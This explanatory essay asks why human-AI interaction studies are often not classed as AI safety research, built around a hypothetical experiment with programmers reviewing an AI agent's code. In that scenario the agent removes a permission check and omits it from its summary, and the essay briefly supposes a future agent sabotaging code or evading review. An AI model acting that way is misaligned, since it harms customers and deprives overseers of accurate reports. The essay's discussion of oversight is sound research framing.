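# Why human-AI interaction research is often not counted as AI safety research

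## The research communities and the question of classification

Human-AI interaction is the part of human-computer interaction (HCI) that studies how people use, supervise or work alongside AI systems. AI safety is, loosely, research meant to prevent harm from AI. Many who use the term for their own work are mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers in both fields have reason to study what happens when people must judge an AI system's work. But these studies often have other labels, such as usability, responsible AI or present-day harm, and many researchers do not count them as AI safety.

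### One experiment under three labels

In a hypothetical study, researchers show 120 professional programmers a series of code changes written by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps (here, reading files, editing them and running tests) instead of only answering a question. Each programmer reads every change with the agent's own summary of it, then approves it, corrects it or sends it back. Most of the changes are sound, but one contains a serious error. While tidying an online shop's billing code, the agent removed the check that stops one customer from opening another's invoices. The automatic tests still pass because none of them covers that check, and the summary doesn't mention the removal.

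Half of the programmers are randomly assigned an ordinary review screen, with the summary at the top and the changed lines below. The other half get an interface that separately lists every edit that affects permissions, passwords or payments and requires a decision on each. The researchers count how many people in each group approve the faulty change. Approving it is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. The researchers also record how long the reviews take and how often programmers reject sound changes, because a reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, but such a review would be useless.

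A company that sells coding agents could present this experiment as product design. Usability means how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users reach particular goals with a system, and the experiment directly measures effectiveness and efficiency. The paper would describe the new screen in detail, compare error detection with time spent, perhaps include a questionnaire on how much the programmers liked the screen, and end with advice for designers of programming tools.

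The same data would also support a paper on present-day harm, the harm that deployed AI systems already cause. This paper would focus on the shop's customers, who never agreed to let an AI agent near their invoices. The introduction would cover past leaks and discuss who should answer for the error, the programmer who approved it or the company whose agent wrote it. Taxonomies of AI harm also cover the programmer's part in the error. One described in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) includes "autonomy harms", which arise when users come to rely too much on a model.

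A researcher worried about powerful AI treats the programmer as a proxy for any human overseer and the missing check as a proxy for sabotage. A future system that pursued goals its operators did not share might, for example, quietly delete a permission check so that it could exploit the gap later. The paper would then examine how much protection human review gives, and it would cite work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose abilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's.

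All three papers have the same participants, code and numbers. They differ in the prior work they discuss and in the claim they must support with evidence from elsewhere. The product designers' paper depends on programmers being willing to put up with the new screen outside a laboratory. The paper on present-day harm depends on errors of this sort reaching the public. The paper on control requires the largest inference, from an honest mistake by a current agent to deliberate concealment by a stronger one.

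### HCI and three of its conferences

HCI studies how people use computers and designs systems around them. According to a short history in *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the field began with the quantitative methods of computer science and engineering. Later generations brought in theories from cognitive science and from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Researchers who used interviews and observation had to argue for their place. Much of the field's evidence comes from human-participant research, which collects new data from people through experiments, surveys, interviews or fieldwork. The programmer study is an example. Other HCI researchers build systems, write theory or criticise existing technology.

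In *HCC Is All You Need*, Gilbert (2024) places HCI within the wider field of human-centred computing and names CHI, CSCW and FAccT among that field's venues. All three are conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Conferences matter more in computer science than in most disciplines because a paper in peer-reviewed proceedings has the same standing as a journal article.

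CHI, the ACM Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, is by CHI 2027's description the leading international conference on HCI. The 2026 conference received 6,730 submissions. CHI 2027 received 7,743 complete submissions, and its organisers rejected more than a third of them before full review. The papers vary widely. In *Finding the Right Reviewers* (2026), Cox, Tang and colleagues, who help run the selection of papers, mention health interventions, computational models, fabrication techniques, works of theory and autoethnographies, in which researchers study their own experience. All papers must make a clear contribution to HCI. CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* allows organisers to reject a paper without review if it has no context in the HCI literature, although the paper need not cite earlier CHI work. The programmer experiment would fit easily if the paper connected it to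 what HCI researchers already know about reviewing, trust or interface design.

CSCW, the conference on computer-supported cooperative work and social computing, covers groups, organisations, communities and networks. CSCW researchers study how people collaborate through technology, using methods that range from ethnography to the analysis of millions of posts. They also build collaborative systems and write theory. The papers appear in a journal, the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*, and from 2027 CSCW also gives presentation slots to suitable papers from a second journal, *ToCHI*. CSCW's 2026 *Call for Papers* excludes research that mainly benefits individual users, such as research on a single user collaborating with any number of AI agents. The experiment as described would therefore fall outside CSCW's scope. It could qualify if it instead studied teams of programmers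 who divided the reviewing among themselves and sometimes each assumed that a colleague had checked the permissions.

FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, draws on law, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computer science. Researchers there audit algorithms for discrimination, examine regulation, interview affected people and question who holds power over data and systems. For its 2027 meeting, FAccT invites work on inappropriate reliance and overtrust, and on human-in-the-loop systems, in which a person checks or shares in a computer's decisions. The programmer experiment fits both topics. FAccT also invites work on "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", which treat the technology and the people and institutions around it as one system. The organisers rule out work on "purely hypothetical concerns" and work that does not engage deeply with the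 social side of computing. That might exclude a paper that discussed only sabotage by future systems, but it would not exclude one about leaked invoices.

### The AI safety community

The AI safety community comprises the researchers, laboratories, institutes and funders who call their work "AI safety". It grew out of concern about AI far more advanced than anything that existed at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, wrote about recursive self-improvement, the possibility that an AI system could repeatedly redesign itself to be more capable. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached academic readers with the thought experiment of a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre at Berkeley for what he calls human-compatible AI. *The perils of AI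 safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces this lineage and adds that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as fringe.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe overlapping groups that have come together since the early 2000s around effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and effort), longtermism (the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the study of threats to humanity's existence. Student societies, career advice and web forums brought in new members. Ahmed and colleagues contrast this community with the "AI ethics" community, whose members stress well-documented harms that AI systems cause now. Many AI ethics researchers publish at FAccT.

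The technical field became more defined in the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use. It focused early on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what people intend. Its researchers have since expanded into other work, including tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for reading a model's internal workings, and proposals for regulation. They work in AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Not all of them share the field's early concerns, and some of their work deals with ordinary faults in current systems.

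AI safety researchers publish differently from HCI researchers. They submit papers to large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, but much of their work appears first as a preprint, a paper put online before peer review. Some of it appears as a post on LessWrong, a discussion site with roots in Yudkowsky's circle, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. The usual reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very long in such a fast-moving field. Researchers outside universities have given David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, other reasons: the people they want to reach are already their colleagues, they do not know how to write a machine-learning paper, and they are busy.

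The programmer experiment would reach readers much sooner through a forum than through a conference. The submission deadline for CHI 2027 was 10 September 2026, with final decisions due on 17 December and the conference the following May. On a forum, the researchers could post their results the day they finished the analysis and have comments by that evening, though the commenters would be self-selected and have no duty to check the statistics. The researchers could also do both. HCI researchers post preprints too, and CSCW allows them.

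### What a label changes

A label such as "usability" or "AI safety" affects the people around a study rather than its data. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a discipline shape what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's research, and who is treated as an expert in public debate. They add that these effects grow stronger as conferences, funding bodies and university departments form along the same lines.

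Most simply, where the experiment is published affects who reads it. Someone who designs programming tools might find it through CHI's proceedings and never open the Alignment Forum, while someone who works on scalable oversight might do the reverse. The title and keywords also matter, because someone searching for "sabotage" will not find a paper labeled "code review interfaces".

Reviewing depends on labels more formally. For CHI 2026, authors had to suggest topical subcommittees to handle their papers. *Selecting a Subcommittee* lists more than 15, including user experience and usability, computational interaction, and critical computing and social justice, but none named for AI safety. The organisers advised authors to pick the one that would most fully appreciate their contribution. The choice could affect whether a paper was considered in scope. The computational interaction subcommittee,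 for example, warned that empirical studies of existing language models were probably out of scope unless they advanced computational theories, models or interaction methods.

CHI has since dropped the subcommittees. For 2027, authors choose descriptors for their paper's domain, method, participants and main contribution, which the organisers use to find suitable reviewers. Cox and colleagues hope this will reduce authors' familiar complaint that reviewers "didn't get it". The old keywords, they found, were too broad. In 2026, authors attached "User Experience Design" to 11.6% of submissions, so the keyword did little to help organisers find reviewers for a particular paper. Cox and colleagues also stress that the descriptors are for matching papers with reviewers and do not define what counts as CHI research.

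Reviewers from different fields would question the programmer experiment in different ways. A specialist in programming tools might ask whether the new screen works better than the review software companies already use. Someone who studies accountability could object that the experiment treats a fault in the agent as the programmer's fault. A scalable-oversight researcher would probably ask whether an agent could learn to evade the list of sensitive edits. All three points are fair, and authors who prepared for one may have no answer to the others.

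Funding also depends on how research is classified. The US National Science Foundation has a programme for human-centred computing, to which an HCI laboratory could apply. Federal agencies have shown less interest in alignment research, according to Transformer, so many AI safety organisations rely on donors who worry about the effects of very powerful AI. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $205 million to groups working on such AI between January 2024 and late 2025. It is also Transformer's main funder. A company might pay for the experiment as product research and keep the results private.

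Governments look for advisers in fields whose names they know. Ahmed and colleagues report that public discussion of existential risk led policy-makers on both sides of the Atlantic to turn to the AI safety community for solutions. Paul Christiano, for example, founded the Alignment Research Center after working at OpenAI, and by 2025 was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An official drafting rules on human review of AI-written code would find the programmer experiment useful, but might not think to look for it among papers on interface design.

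### Three questions to keep apart

People who argue over whether a study like this one is AI safety research may be asking any of three questions. One is what the study is about, which a reader can tell from the paper. This study is about people's ability to catch a serious error in an AI agent's work, whichever conference accepts it.

A study's topic is often a poor guide to its researchers' employers, training, funders and colleagues. The organisers of CHI 2026 included employees of Apple, Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind, so some of the companies that build advanced AI employ HCI researchers. A researcher can also belong to both the HCI and AI safety communities, or move from one to the other without changing subject.

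Whether the work reduces catastrophic risk depends on whether anybody adopts the new interface and whether a result about today's agents holds for more capable ones. It also depends on what companies do next, since a firm whose programmers catch more errors might respond by handing more work to its agents. The effect therefore can't be inferred from the topic or the researchers' affiliations. An HCI laboratory with no interest in catastrophic risk could reduce it a little by running the experiment, while a safety institute that ran the same experiment to reduce that risk could have no effect.

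## What counts as AI safety research

Whether the programmer experiment counts as AI safety research depends partly on what "AI safety" means, and people disagree about that. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions of the field and argue for the broadest. The experiment could count under all three, but it would have to meet different conditions for each.

### Three conceptions

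Harding and Kirk-Giannini call their own view the Safety Conception: a research project counts as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. It doesn't matter how large the harm is or when it occurs. The field therefore includes both a study of discriminatory hiring software and a philosophical paper on whether a future system would have reasons to seek power.

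The experiment clearly counts here if the researchers ran it to keep errors like the missing permission check from reaching the shop's customers. A leak of invoices is a harm, and the researchers don't have to show that it could become a disaster. The product team's version is less certain. It would not count if the team wanted only shorter reviews and happier programmers. But few teams have a single goal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow one piece of work to belong to several fields, so the experiment would count if the team also wanted fewer bad approvals.

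The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future AI systems. Under it, one shop's invoices don't matter in themselves, and the experiment counts only if researchers can learn something from it about a much worse case. That requires that companies keep relying on people to approve the work of far more capable agents, that people miss deliberate sabotage for some of the same reasons they miss an honest mistake, and that a list of sensitive edits remain useful against an agent that understands how the list works. The experiment can't establish any of this on its own.

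Safety engineering tries to reduce harm from engineered systems such as aircraft and power stations. Safety engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to lower the total risk. Many researchers think AI developers should borrow these methods. The Engineering Conception goes further and counts work as AI safety only to the extent that it applies these methods to AI. In the experiment, the hazard is that an agent deletes a check and the code still passes the automatic tests. The share of programmers who approve the deletion is an estimate of how often the last barrier fails, and the new screen is a proposed safeguard. The experiment would count only if the researchers made it part of an analysis of the whole billing system, including how often agents delete such checks and what happens when they do. Interviews about why programmers trusted the agent would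 count only if they fed into such an analysis.

Studying human reviewers fits within safety engineering, where researchers have long worked on overload and distraction caused by badly designed interfaces. Fearnley and Habli (2025) make this point in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of a pilot who reacts late because the cockpit displays are too crowded. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) similarly treats safety as belonging to a whole system, including its people and the misuse that its designers could have foreseen. Other writers attach safety to the AI system itself. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for example, describes AI safety as an AI system's property of avoiding unintended harm, although it also lists methods of oversight among the field's concerns. Both groups of programmers in the experiment review the work of the same agent, so the new screen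 can have made the system safer only if "the system" includes the screen and the programmer as well as the agent.

### What researchers profess and what they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many people in the field profess the Safety Conception but apply a narrower one. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are using, and its operative concept, which determines how they sort cases. For example, a funder that promised to reduce all harm from AI but rejected every proposal on discrimination as off-topic would have a broad manifest concept and a narrow operative one.

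Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the broad concept in several official descriptions. The US AI Safety Institute, for instance, described its purpose as understanding and mitigating the risks of advanced AI, and set no minimum size for those risks. They support the narrow concept largely with other descriptions. According to the AI Alignment Forum's welcome page, the site exists foremost because misaligned powerful AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduces "AGI safety" through the fear that humanity could lose control of its future to more intelligent machines. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat "AGI safety" as another name for AI safety and note that Samuel Bowman used the two terms interchangeably in a 2022 guide.

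These quotations show that narrow definitions are common. They are weaker evidence of the definition people use in practice, which may differ from the one they state on a welcome page. Ngo may have been writing about only one part of a larger field. Decisions about whom to fund, publish or consult would be better evidence.

One such decision is whom to interview as an expert. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and which research would do most to prevent one. Everyone he approached already accepted, at least to some degree, that AI was an existential risk. McLean rightly lists this as a bias in his sample, but it also illustrates the narrow concept in use. A specialist in medical AI errors who doubted the existential risk would have been no less an expert under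 the Safety Conception.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten machine-learning, language-processing and AI ethics conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They chose a narrow definition of safety, centred on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, because companies' safety frameworks rely on it. Of the 2,182 papers that fitted, 72% concerned interpretability (how a model works internally), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the papers that fitted the catastrophic definition therefore covered general methods for studying and shaping models, which researchers could apply to many kinds of harm.

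About 1% of the safety papers included a study of people, compared with about 10% of the AI ethics papers. Silva and Oduro may have missed much of the relevant research with human participants, because the ten conferences include FAccT but neither CHI nor CSCW, and they classified papers by title and abstract alone. Still, an experiment with 120 programmers would be unusual among these safety papers because of its method, even if the paper discussed catastrophe.

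### How the term acquired its meanings

David Krueger, a Montreal professor, has been in the field long enough to remember other uses of the term "AI safety". In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, he writes that people concerned about extinction adopted the term around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016).

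That agenda is worded broadly. Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had rewarded it for leaving vases alone. They said a productive discussion did not require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make it needlessly speculative. They expected their work to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. They supported work on fairness, privacy and the economic effects of AI, but treated these as separate topics and did not cover them.

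Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, described safety research as machine-learning research meant to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Two of the four authors had also worked on the 2016 agenda. The 2021 paper added deliberate attacks, malicious use and the institutions around AI to the accidents covered in 2016, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes its scope as wider. It again left out fairness, privacy and ethics, while expressing strong support for them. Although the later agenda covers more causes of harm, its definition puts more weight on rare and distant harms.

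Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite that definition as evidence for the Catastrophic Conception and read "long-tail" as roughly "catastrophic". The examples in the agenda only partly support this reading. They include the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value, but also stop signs that are tilted or partly hidden. A car that misreads one of these signs can kill someone, but it doesn't threaten civilisation. "Long-tail" here seems to mean rare, whether or not the event is catastrophic.

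In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that they had written the 2021 agenda for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. This fits Krueger's account of a broad public label with a narrower concern behind it. Some readers still saw that concern in the 2016 agenda. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines AI safety as a field focused on long-term risks from AGI and in the next sentence cites the 2016 agenda as a landmark. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes that agenda as a technical version of worries that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had raised as philosophy.

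Both agendas come close to covering the programmer experiment. By the 2016 definition, deleting the permission check is an accident much like breaking the vase, because the code can be tidy and pass its test without the check. The 2021 agenda comes closer. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that people who can't tell when to trust a system and when to override it may defer to it too much, which is overreliance. But they proposed to help those people by changing the model, chiefly by calibrating it so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. For side effects, Amodei and colleagues also mostly discussed changes to how an agent learns, such as penalizing it for disturbing its surroundings. A researcher could therefore accept either agenda in full and still not think of testing a different review screen.

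According to Krueger, the broad label "AI safety" succeeded so well that people worried about extinction found it too diluted and promoted "AI existential safety" instead. When Krueger became a research director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, his fellow director, Yarin Gal, accepted the label "AI safety" for his own work but not "AI existential safety". Krueger writes that "AI safety" has since become shorthand for existential safety again, though it covers other concerns too. He also describes a turn towards "AI security" after the Trump administration and technology interests used safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss it. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

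This is one participant's recollection, which he offers as his own view. Histories that start elsewhere give the term a different original meaning. Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. From that starting point, existential risk and systemic injustice are both later additions. The programmer experiment fits this older tradition only partly. The tradition covers the badly designed screen but not obviously the harm, because a leaked invoice injures nobody and damages no property.

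### Critch's three terms

In a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to distinguish terms that people around him used almost interchangeably. He defines AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks in general, which includes making self-driving cars safe. He defines AI existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as bad, morally, as human extinction. He uses "alignment" in its usual sense, to mean that a system does, or tries to do, what a person or institution wants.

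Critch thought each of the three deserved attention under its own name. If people said "AI safety" when they privately meant preventing extinction, he expected that newcomers interested in cars would keep using the term in its everyday sense, and extinction would never get a discussion of its own. He was more worried about people confusing alignment with existential safety. Most alignment research at the time concerned one person and one AI system, and he argued that many well-aligned systems, each serving different people, could still together cause a disaster.

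Under these definitions, the programmer experiment is AI safety research. It counts as existential safety research only with the extra claims that the Catastrophic Conception also requires. It is less closely related to alignment, because the new screen helps someone notice that the agent has failed but does not make the agent try harder to do what the shop wants.

### Aim and effect

The Safety Conception classifies research by its aim. One could instead classify it by its likely effect, and the two tests can disagree.

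Suppose a company adds the list of sensitive edits to its review screen only to save programmers' time. The list also doubles the number of dangerous changes they catch, and competitors copy it. Judged by its effect, this is good safety research, even though safety was not its aim. Now suppose a university group designs the same screen to prevent leaks. A firm adopts it, decides that reviewing has become easy, and cuts its reviewers from four to one. More faulty changes then reach customers than before. The university's project counts as safety research if judged by its aim, but not if judged by its effect.

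When Critch scored ten research areas for their helpfulness to existential safety, he judged them by their effects. He considered how people would probably use the results, without assuming that those people would share his goals. However, he was advising researchers on what to work on and did not propose excluding low-scoring areas from the field.

Defining AI safety research by its effects has odd consequences. The philosopher Inchul Yum has argued that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe, because an AI system that reliably obeys its user is also more useful to a malicious user. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, gives reasons to doubt this. If effects decided what counts, they would be disagreeing about whether alignment, one of the field's central topics, is AI safety research at all. It is more natural to say that they disagree about whether a part of AI safety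 research does any good. The definition is also hard to apply in time, since a conference has to sort its submissions within weeks, before anyone knows which firms will adopt a new screen or how many reviewers they will dismiss.

The test of aim is difficult to apply because it requires deciding whose aim counts and where to look for it. If the aim is taken from a paper's introduction, researchers could change whether the same experiment counts as safety research by rewriting two pages. Reviewers can't apply the test if it depends on private motives. It would be better to judge the aim by what the study was designed to find out. The experimenters planted a dangerous error and counted the people who approved it, and it's hard to see why they would have done so unless they wanted to know how to prevent such approvals.

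Harding and Kirk-Giannini use both tests. They decide whether research counts as AI safety research by its aim, but they recommend a community that ranks projects by their expected contribution to reducing harm.

### The argument for the Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument is about what "AI safety" ought to mean. They call their method conceptual engineering, which involves deciding what purposes a concept should serve and then choosing the version that serves them best. The two purposes they name are to explain what makes the field's typical research programmes one field and to help reduce the harm that AI causes.

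The explanatory purpose requires a concept that captures what unites AI safety research. Philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power seems to have little in common with technical work on detecting unusual inputs, but both aim to prevent harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any narrower concept would exclude typical work. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods have no deep connection with catastrophe in particular. For example, a language model can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, namely what was in its training data. The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosophy of power-seeking and many proposals for regulation. A concept broader than the Safety Conception would include projects that don't share the aim that unites the field.

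A defender of the Catastrophic Conception can partly answer this by saying that researchers may experiment on today's models to learn about tomorrow's, just as biologists study mice to learn about people. The experiments would then belong to the field because of their purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this needs an additional premise, separate from the experiment's own contribution, that lessons from present systems carry over to future ones. Two teams could run similar experiments, and only the one already convinced of the catastrophic view would think to add the premise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. The complaint has some force for human-AI interaction, where researchers who carefully measure overreliance may not usually write about superintelligence. It also applies, less strongly, to the Safety Conception if "aim" means only the aim stated in the introduction.

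The argument from harm reduction starts from the premise that a field's boundaries influence research priorities and expert advice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini then compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, the second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering methods. The second and third will sometimes pass over a project that would have prevented more harm than the one they chose. They also miss what specialists in present harms could have taught them about catastrophic ones. A narrow definition also lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safety Conception is also better for reducing harm.

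The argument is weakest where it moves from the definition to the first community, whose members rank projects by merit and apparently do it well. A real funder who adopts the Safety Conception has more eligible projects but no better way to compare them.

### The risk of dilution

The strongest objection to a broad definition of AI safety is that a label covering every harm from AI no longer directs limited money, reviewers and officials' attention to the worst harms. People who fear extinction are not the only ones who make this kind of complaint. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, objected that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli quote him when discussing the costs of a broader concept, but they also see benefits. One is that people who must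 say which harms they mean will argue more clearly about trade-offs.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that the Safety Conception only removes the automatic priority given to work on catastrophic risk. A community that ranks projects by merit will still put such work first if it is the best way to reduce harm. If it isn't, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect, giving it priority makes people less safe.

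This is right about ideal rankings, but the objection is about actual ones. A funder might have to choose between the programmer experiment and a study of how a much more capable agent might hide sabotage from its reviewers. The funder can estimate the benefit of the first fairly easily from past leaks and error rates, but estimating the benefit of the second requires guesses about systems that nobody has built. Cautious committees tend to prefer what they can measure, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves observe that work on existing systems is easier to assess. A separate budget for catastrophic risk is one way to correct for that preference. It would be a poor correction if the risk turned out to be very small, so people who disagree about the label are partly disagreeing about how likely catastrophe is.

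Critch's terms let funders keep a budget for catastrophic risk without narrowing the field. "AI safety" can stay broad while "existential safety" names a specialism within it, just as cancer research has its own charities but cardiology is still part of medicine. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose any separate discipline for existential risk because they think researchers doing the two kinds of work have too much to learn from each other. They want both kinds of work presented at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to merge their "ethics" and "safety" teams. A specialism needn't prevent any of that. Under Critch's terms, the programmer experiment would be AI safety research without further argument, and the researchers would need the extra claims about sabotage and future agents only when they applied for money reserved for catastrophic risk.

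### What the broad conception leaves out

Even the Safety Conception leaves out some worthwhile research on AI and people. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much research on power and legitimacy, which concerns who may make decisions with AI and by what right. Research on accountability often seeks justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and may include no plan for preventing further cases. Similarly, a person whom an algorithm has refused a loan may deserve an explanation, even if it improves no future decision. Work on human flourishing, such as research on new forms of political representation that AI might make possible, also falls outside the conception. Research that questions whether some outcome is a harm at all, or whether anyone can measure it, often does too.

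HCI researchers do a good deal of this work, and they could run several studies at the online shop. They might ask whether its customers should have had a say before an AI agent touched the billing code, or what the shop owes the people whose invoices leaked. They might follow the programmers for a year to learn whether any of them find it worthwhile to approve an agent's changes. None of these studies has to aim at preventing harm, and a researcher could justify each of them without calling it AI safety.

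## How the work came to be labelled product usability

Researchers may publish a study of dangerous errors as usability research partly because of what "usability" means and partly because HCI developed around products that people could refuse to use. Even the broadest definition of AI safety doesn't explain that choice.

### What usability and safety measure

The definition of usability given earlier follows ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), part 11 of ISO 9241, which defines usability for "specified users", "specified goals" and a "specified context of use". Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve those goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and materials used in relation to the results. Satisfaction is how far people's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. Usability in this sense is an outcome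 of use rather than an attribute of the product, so the same review screen could be usable for a senior programmer with plenty of time but not for a trainee working late at night.

Safety, in the engineering sense described above, is the absence of unacceptable risk, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. This definition does not cover how long the work takes or whether people enjoy it.

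A review screen can score well on usability and badly on safety, or the reverse. Suppose each programmer in the review experiment sees 20 changes, 19 of them sound. Someone who glances at all 20 and approves them makes the right decision 95% of the time, finishes early and may well like the screen, but misses the one dangerous change. If the shop's agent makes 5,000 changes a year and removes a permission check in one of every 1,000, this kind of review lets five removals reach customers each year. Now suppose a different screen forces programmers to retype every line that affects permissions. They catch nine removals in ten, so the expected number reaching customers falls to one every two years, but they take three times as long and hate the tool.

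ISO treats "avoidance of harm from use" as an outcome distinct from usability, but links the two by giving reduced risk of use errors as one reason to care about usability. It counts harm to the health, safety or finances of anyone affected, which would include a customer who lost money through a leaked invoice. A use error is something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. Approving the faulty change fits that description. ISO prefers the term "use error" to "user error" because it does not imply that the user is to blame.

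Usability is defined in terms of "specified" goals, so whether it covers safety depends on which goals the evaluator picks. If an evaluator chose the goal "let no change expose a customer's data", effectiveness would measure what a safety engineer wants to know. For much of HCI's history, however, evaluators had reasons to pick other goals.

### Pilots and plant operators

Research on people and machines began with users who could not choose their equipment. Grudin (2012), in *A Moving Target*, traces it through early time-and-motion studies of factory work to the Second World War, when simple flaws in aircraft controls and escape hatches led to lost aircraft and thousands of casualties. Psychologists and engineers began to study how to design equipment that pilots could master. After the war, people called this work "human factors" or "ergonomics". Pilots could not turn down an aeroplane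 with difficult controls, so the air force trained them to use it. Researchers tried to shorten the training, but they cared more about making skilled performance fast and reliable.

Nuclear power became another concern of the field. One presidential address to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) mentions problems of nuclear power control alongside specialisms in aviation and aerospace. For people who run power plants, Grudin writes, reducing errors is critical, faster performance is welcome and other goals matter less. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why preventing errors matters more than making a control panel pleasant to use. A control-room light showed that the system had signalled a relief valve to close, but not whether the valve had closed. It had stuck open, the operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted.

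### Customers who could walk away

Computing at first had a similar division between machines and the staff who had to run them. That changed in the early 1980s, when cheaper computers such as the IBM PC and the Apple Macintosh created a market for packaged software. For the first time, companies were selling to large numbers of people with no technical background who would get little or no training. Grudin calls this discretionary use, and he considers it the main difference between CHI and the older human factors field. To sell to these people, companies hired experimental psychologists to study them.

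More than 1,000 people attended the first CHI conference in 1983, and psychologists working in industry dominated the programme. The Human Factors Society co-sponsored that conference but never did so again. CHI kept the subtitle "Human Factors in Computing Systems" while its researchers moved away from the field of human factors. Stuart Card, one of the psychologists who shaped CHI, later recalled rewriting the 1986 call for papers to stress computer science because he "was afraid that it would just become human factors again."

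New users required different measurements. Consumers often respond to a product's immediate appeal and their first few minutes with it, so a company gains more from removing obvious problems than from perfecting the work of experts. CHI researchers found that feedback from a few participants was often enough, and they adopted quick methods, such as asking people to think aloud as they worked. These methods are good at finding common difficulties but not rare, serious ones. If one user in 100 makes a particular dangerous mistake, a test with five people has about a 5% chance of revealing it. Even a test with 60 people, the number in each half of the programmer experiment, would reveal it less than half the time.

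Grudin took part in much of this history, worked at Microsoft when he wrote it, and presents it as one perspective among several. He also treats discretion as a matter of degree. An airline's booking clerk has to use the reservation system, while a traveller booking a flight at home can try another site. This makes the programmer experiment harder to classify. Programmers were the first profession to use computers directly by choice, and many early CHI papers were about them. But a programmer whose employer has adopted a coding agent may be more like the booking clerk. By Grudin's distinction, a study of that programmer's errors has at least as much in common with cockpit research as with research on consumer software. The shop's customers have no discretion, since they don't know that the agent exists.

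### Why AI and HCI developed apart

The people building AI mostly took little interest in how others would use it. *AI and HCI* (Grudin, 2009) describes two fields that differed in ambition, timescale and funding. AI researchers wanted to build a rival to human intelligence, and governments paid for expensive machines and tolerated slow progress. Researchers in computer-human interaction (CHI) improved applications that were about to reach a mass market, with support from companies that wanted results soon.

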